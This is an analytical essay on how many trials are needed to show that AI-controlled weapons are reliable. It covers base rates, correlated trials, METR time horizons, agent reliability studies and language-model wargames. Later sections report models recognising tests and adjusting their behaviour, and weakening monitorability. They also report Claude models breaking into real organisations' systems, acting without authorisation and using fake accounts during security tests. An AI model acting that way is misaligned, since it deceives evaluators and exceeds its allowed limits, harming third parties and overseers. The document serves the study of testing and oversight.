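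A test strict enough to reject unreliable weapons can also reject reliable ones. If the limit is one failure in 1,000 attacks, a drone that fails once in 3,000 has only a third of the allowed failure rate, but it has just a 37 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. The remedy is a longer test that allows some failures. If the army plans 10,500 trials and allows five failures, the same drone passes about 86 per cent of the time, while a drone with a failure rate just over the limit still passes only 5 per cent of the time.

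The army has to choose its testing plan before it begins. If it stops after 3,000 trials without a failure but continues to 4,700 whenever it sees one, the risk of passing a drone whose failure rate is exactly at the limit rises from 5 to nearly 8 per cent. The risk is even higher with repeated attempts. If a company puts five successive versions of a model through the 3,000-trial test, which allows no failures, and each version fails on average once in 1,000 attacks, there is a 23 per cent chance that at least one passes by luck, and the public might hear only about that one.

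### False alarms when targets are rare

When tanks were rare, the drone that mistook one civilian vehicle in ten for a tank attacked mostly civilian vehicles. A far more accurate model can have the same problem. Suppose a model sorts objects into hostile and harmless, gets 99 per cent of each kind right, and works where 1 object in 100 is hostile. Among 10,000 objects, it correctly raises the alarm for 99 of the 100 hostile ones and wrongly raises it for 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so half of its alarms are false. If only 1 object in 1,000 were hostile, about ten alarms in every eleven would be false.

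In the first case, 99 in 100 alarms would be right only if the model misjudged no more than about 1 harmless object in 10,000. By the rule of three, showing that takes about 30,000 trials with harmless objects and no errors. A weapons range has plenty of targets but few school buses, tractors or ambulances, so a programme that tests what is easy to test will mostly gather evidence about how the model handles targets, and too little about how often it misjudges harmless objects.

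### Where the calculation breaks down

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent, but trials of a model rarely are. If 100 flights take place on the same day over the same valley, one odd shadow could cause all of them to fail. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of trials in each group and r measures how similar the results are within a group. Suppose the army flies 3,000 times, in 30 days of 100 flights, and r is 0.1. The divisor is 10.9, so the flights are equivalent to only about 275 independent trials. Even if no flight failed, the army could claim a failure rate below about 1.1 per cent, not 0.1 per cent.

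Repeating a test in the same situation adds even less. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports results for OpenAI's GPT-5 on software tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to the limit of its ability. The model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Testers would learn nothing about the tasks a model always fails from ten more runs of a task it always completes. An army should therefore measure how much it has tested a model by the number of different situations covered, not the number of runs.

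Shared errors also make a fleet's failures more likely to happen together. Suppose each of 1,000 drones makes one wrong attack in every 1,000, and each attacks once per operation. If the drones fail independently, an operation will produce about one wrong attack on average. If they all run the same model and make the same mistakes, about one operation in 1,000 will produce 1,000 wrong attacks, and the rest will produce none. The average is the same in both cases, and trials would rarely reveal the difference, because a cause that appears once in 1,000 operations will probably not appear during testing.

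An enemy makes the problem worse by choosing the conditions the model faces. A pattern of netting that confuses the model might turn up in one natural scene in 100,000, too rarely to affect any trial, but an enemy who discovered it would put it on every truck. Testers can hire people to attack the model, as in computer security, and should report how long the attackers took to succeed. But if no attack succeeds in six months, testers still can't calculate a failure rate, because the next attacker may be cleverer.

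Even a large number of trials cannot show how reliable a system is in conditions the trials left out. The M85 bomblet failed about ten times as often in Lebanon as on the range. To see how this can happen, suppose the drone never errs in clear weather but picks the wrong target in half its attacks in fog, and fog covers 5 per cent of its missions. Its overall failure rate is 2.5 per cent, but an army that tested it only on clear days would never see a mistake.

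Engineers can avoid some of this testing. To show that an airliner will have a fatal fault less than once in a billion flight hours, they analyse the design, test parts separately and show that a disaster would need several unrelated parts to fail together, rather than flying it for three billion hours. That works because they understand how the parts behave. When nobody can fully explain how a model works, the case for its reliability has to rest much more on trials, so the number of trials matters more. Research that made models easier to explain could reduce the amount of testing needed.

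### Time horizons and the 50 per cent standard

METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of AI progress, reveals little about reliability. METR, a non-profit evaluator, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. It gives a model many tasks, fits a curve to the successes and failures, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. That length is the model's time horizon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's tasks, which are largely about software, horizons double about every 3.6 months.

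That is rapid progress, but an army would have no use for a weapon that was right half the time. METR also estimates horizons at 80 per cent success, but not at 99 per cent. It explains that this would require many more tasks, and very short ones, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. One mislabelled answer in 100 tasks hardly affects an estimate of 50 per cent success, but it is as large as the whole error rate at 99 per cent.

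A rough extrapolation shows how much the required success rate matters. Suppose a model has a horizon of 27 hours at 50 per cent success and about five and a half hours at 80 per cent. If the kind of curve METR uses still held at higher success rates, the horizon would be about eight minutes at 99 per cent and about half a minute at 99.9. Nobody has measured the last two figures, and the curve may well have a different shape so far from the data. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace. If METR is right, half a minute would become an hour in about two years, so a high standard is no reason to assume that a restriction will last for decades.

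The level of a model's time horizon is also much less certain than the rate at which horizons grow. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, noted that METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's older test suite had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. A forum analysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent under every variation the writer tried, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This uncertainty is a bigger problem for someone deciding whether to lift a restriction than for a forecaster, who can rely on the trend, because the decision depends on the level.

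The length of a task is a poor guide to its difficulty. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally hard for the AIs. A gunner recognises a tank in seconds, but a model that can do a day of programming may still make that judgement less reliably. METR expects time horizons to vary enormously between kinds of work. It has looked at some other fields, including self-driving, in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), but not at targeting.

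Models also do worse on tasks where answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results have limited relevance to weapons. Models may improve at recognizing tanks as fast as they have at coding, because the answers can be checked, but there is no such check for whether ten civilian deaths would be excessive.

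Models appear less reliable in everyday use than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark-based horizons at 80 per cent success with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. The benchmark horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal one and 41 times longer than Google's. Part of this gap may come from his method, since he estimated the benchmark horizons from a different index. But even if he is wrong by a factor of five, the benchmarks would still have predicted ordinary work poorly, although nobody in those offices was trying to make the model fail.

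### Reliability apart from accuracy

Average accuracy also doesn't show how a system fails. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) separated accuracy from four other qualities: whether an AI agent behaves the same way each time, whether it still works after small changes, whether it reports less confidence when it is likely to be wrong, and how much damage its mistakes do. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. One has 165 general research tasks. The other simulates an airline's customer service, and they used only its 26 tasks without known errors. They ran every task five times, reworded the instructions, made some tools fail and asked the agents how confident they were.

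They measured consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on a task. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds four times in five scores only 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. They deliberately left out how well the agent performs, because a predictable failure is easier to guard against than a random one.

Over 24 months, accuracy rose a lot but overall reliability improved only slightly. Agents that could do a task often failed when they tried it again. Most handled broken tools well, but many did worse after a harmless rewording of their instructions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The newest models were better at judging how confident to be, and they broke far fewer rules. On the research tasks, though, they had not become noticeably better at telling their right answers from their wrong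 ones, an ability a weapon would need in order to hold fire when it is likely to be wrong.

This is probably the most useful of the general studies for anyone thinking about weapons, because the four qualities would matter in a drone as much as in an airline's chatbot. But the scores do not carry over to weapons, since the researchers tested no models released since the middle of the year, used tasks that involve no sensors, and left out deliberate attacks. The samples are also far too small for a safety claim. Even if a model broke no rules in all 130 airline runs, and the runs were independent, the rule of three would still allow a violation rate of up to 2.3 per cent. Rabanser and colleagues cite an industrial standard that requires the chance of a dangerous failure to be below 1 in 100,000.

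They also suggest that agents should have to be more reliable the more autonomous they are. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten may be a good assistant to someone who checks its work but unacceptable when nobody does. This would support a higher threshold for a model that attacks targets than for one that proposes them, provided the person checking the proposals catches the errors.

Some industries are beginning to write down such requirements. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends repeated runs, separate scores instead of a combined one, and minimum results set before testing starts. It also recommends that testers record how often an agent attempts a forbidden action and how often those attempts are blocked. Weapons trials should record both too, because otherwise a test in which a software limit stopped a drone from attacking an ambulance would count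 as a success.

### Language models in wargames

Researchers have also tested language models on military decisions, but mostly on strategy. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, a 2024 paper, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five models in a 14-turn crisis game, with one model at a time running all eight invented countries. All five models sometimes escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran 21 simulated nuclear crises with newer models and reported in early 2026 that at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95 per cent of them.

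Max Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts play out a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and compared their choices with those of simulated teams run by language models. The experts and models broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive and responded strongly to changes in the scenario. In a related study, Aryan Shrivastava, Jessica Hullman and Lamparth repeatedly asked five models the same crisis questions and got answers that differed in substance. For most of the models, rewording a question without changing its meaning could alter the answer more than the models' built-in randomness did.

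These results are a good reason not to let a model advise a president on nuclear war without close supervision. They are weak evidence about drones, because none of the games required a model to recognise anything, and a failure rate can't be calculated when there is no agreed right answer to a crisis. Several of the models are long out of date. The sensitivity to wording is the finding most likely to apply to drones, and it matches what Rabanser and colleagues found with newer models and very different tasks. If a commander's choice of words can change what a drone attacks, trials have to vary the wording of orders as well as the terrain.

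### Models that recognise tests

Unlike a light bulb, a language model might behave differently when it is being tested. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on interviews with 25 experts and a review of research. It reports that frontier models are increasingly able to recognise a test and adjust their behaviour. The experts disagreed about how much weight to give scenarios designed to tempt a model into misbehaving.

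The problem had grown by December. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's most restricted model, considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

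If a model is more careful whenever it suspects a test, only the trials in which it suspects nothing are good evidence about real use. If it suspected a test in 96 per cent of 3,000 trials, 120 trials would remain. If it had no failures in those 120, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its failure rate at 2.5 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for 3,000 trials without a failure.

That calculation is a worst case. A model that identifies a possible test may still behave the same way, and AISI's figure comes from tests of how models behave, not how well they recognize objects in images. A model that only classifies images probably cannot raise its performance for a test. But one that reasons in words about a scene before choosing a target might recognize a military test range, which is hard to disguise, because every building is empty and every tank is unmanned.

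A model can also mistake a real environment for a test, and this has already caused harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though Anthropic found no attempt to hide what they had done.

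These incidents are hard to turn into a failure rate. Anthropic found the first three by searching about 141,000 test runs, and according to TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026) they involved six runs, or about 1 in 23,500. But the right denominator is the number of runs in which a model could reach the internet and had some reason to break in, and that number may be far smaller than 141,000. The first search also missed a set of runs that contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million records, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found nothing else as serious. This is reassuring, though a Claude model could share the blind spots of the models it is checking.

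*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) confirms that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 test runs. AISI had asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and had deliberately given it internet access. As is usual in such tests, the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models were off. The model acted without authorisation in 21 per cent of runs, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 36 per cent.

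Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have realised they were being evaluated. If two expert teams can't settle this from the same runs, a panel reviewing a drone would have the same difficulty.

The causes of these incidents are relevant to weapons, even though none of the models was controlling one and breaking into computers is a different skill from identifying a vehicle. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security practices* (2026) blames poor operational security and two faults in the models, which reasoned their way to convenient conclusions and were willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Armies train constantly with simulated enemies, so a model in a weapon could easily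 mistake a real battle for an exercise, and it might then fire on real people with less care.

Testers can reduce both problems by running the model in the background of real missions, which engineers call shadow mode. The model receives live sensor data and records what it would attack, but has no connection to the weapon. People later compare its choices with what was actually there. This gives the model fewer clues that it is being tested, and it produces thousands of realistic cases. Anthropic could plausibly allow it without lifting its restriction, since no machine would be attacking anything. But a model that learned about the practice might assume that its choices never had consequences, and the tests would not show how an enemy would react to its attacks.

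### When a passed test expires

Directive 3000.09 already requires new trials after changes to a weapon, and frontier models change often. At 20 flights a day, 3,000 trial flights take 150 days, and the developer may have released another model by then.

The army could keep the tested version in service, as long as the vendor agreed not to alter it. Or it could try to reuse some of the evidence for the new version by running both versions on recordings of the old trials. If they chose the same targets in 3,000 independent recordings, the new version would disagree with the old one in fewer than about 1 case in 1,000. Since the old version's failure rate was up to 1 in 1,000, the new version's would be up to about 2 in 1,000, a limit obtained without new flights. The method fails if the recordings are in the new model's training data, and it can't reveal a new weakness in conditions that nobody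 recorded.

New tools can matter as much as a new version of the model. The Claude models that broke into real organisations' systems were dangerous because they had a working internet connection, not because anyone had retrained them. An army that gave its drone's model access to a map database, another drone's camera or orders typed in ordinary language would create new ways for the model to fail. New written instructions would do the same, because models are so sensitive to wording.

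A test result also stops applying when the setting changes, which can happen even if the drone stays in the same place. Refugees may arrive in an empty valley, or the enemy may start using civilian trucks. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests over time for this reason. An army could set an expiry date for the approval, perhaps six months, and list events that would end it sooner, such as a change in the mix of vehicles or a mistaken attack that nobody can explain.

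### Defending a ship and clearing a town

How feasible this is depends mostly on how narrow the use is. Suppose a navy wants a model to defend a ship in the open sea against small attack drones. For decades, navies have had guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, so the task is not new. The model may fire only at small, low-flying uncrewed aircraft that approach within five kilometres of the ship. Ordinary software, separate from the model, enforces the limits on height and distance, and the captain switches the system on only when an attack is likely.

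The navy first has to decide how often the model may shoot at something harmless, such as a friendly drone or a helicopter. Suppose ten harmless aircraft a day come close enough to a ship to require a judgement, or 1,000 in a 100-day deployment. If the navy will accept one wrong shot in ten deployments, the limit is 1 in 10,000 encounters, and the navy needs 30,000 trials in which the model never wrongly decides to fire. Thirty ships running the model in shadow mode would collect that many trials in 100 days. Encounters on the same ship resemble one another, so the navy should plan for several times as many, and a full year would give about 110,000.

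The navy also has to test whether the model stops real attacks. If it will tolerate 1 miss in 100, it needs about 300 shots at target drones without a miss. If it wants the same assurance separately for slow drones, fast drones and swarms, it needs about 900. That is expensive, but a large navy could easily afford it. The trials might still not cover every trick an enemy could use, such as flying a drone close behind a helicopter or disguising it as a bird. The navy would therefore need a team of its own people to try such tricks, and would have to run new trials whenever an enemy tried one it had not tested.

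Suppose an army wants drones to clear a town by finding and attacking fighters on their own. The model has to tell fighters from armed police, from civilians carrying tools, and from people who are wounded or surrendering. With these five kinds of people, four kinds of street, three kinds of weather, day and night, and three common enemy tricks, there are 360 combinations. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 in each combination would take more than a million trials in total, all without a failure. If only 1 person in 100 is a fighter, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would still mean that about one attack in eleven was on somebody else. An army that wanted to cut that to one attack in 100 would need about ten times as many trials.

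Testers would not have to try every combination separately if a model's errors changed smoothly with the light and the weather, because they could use results from some combinations to predict results for others. But models sometimes fail abruptly after a small change, so testers would first have to show that the errors change smoothly, which also takes trials.

More trials would not solve the other problems. Shadow mode works at sea because the navy can usually find out afterwards what an aircraft was. In a town, often nobody can tell whether a dead man with a telephone was directing artillery or calling his family. Actors can play people who surrender, but a model may detect that they are acting. The enemy and residents would behave differently once the drones arrived. Results from one town would also be weak evidence about the next, where people dress, drive and carry weapons differently.
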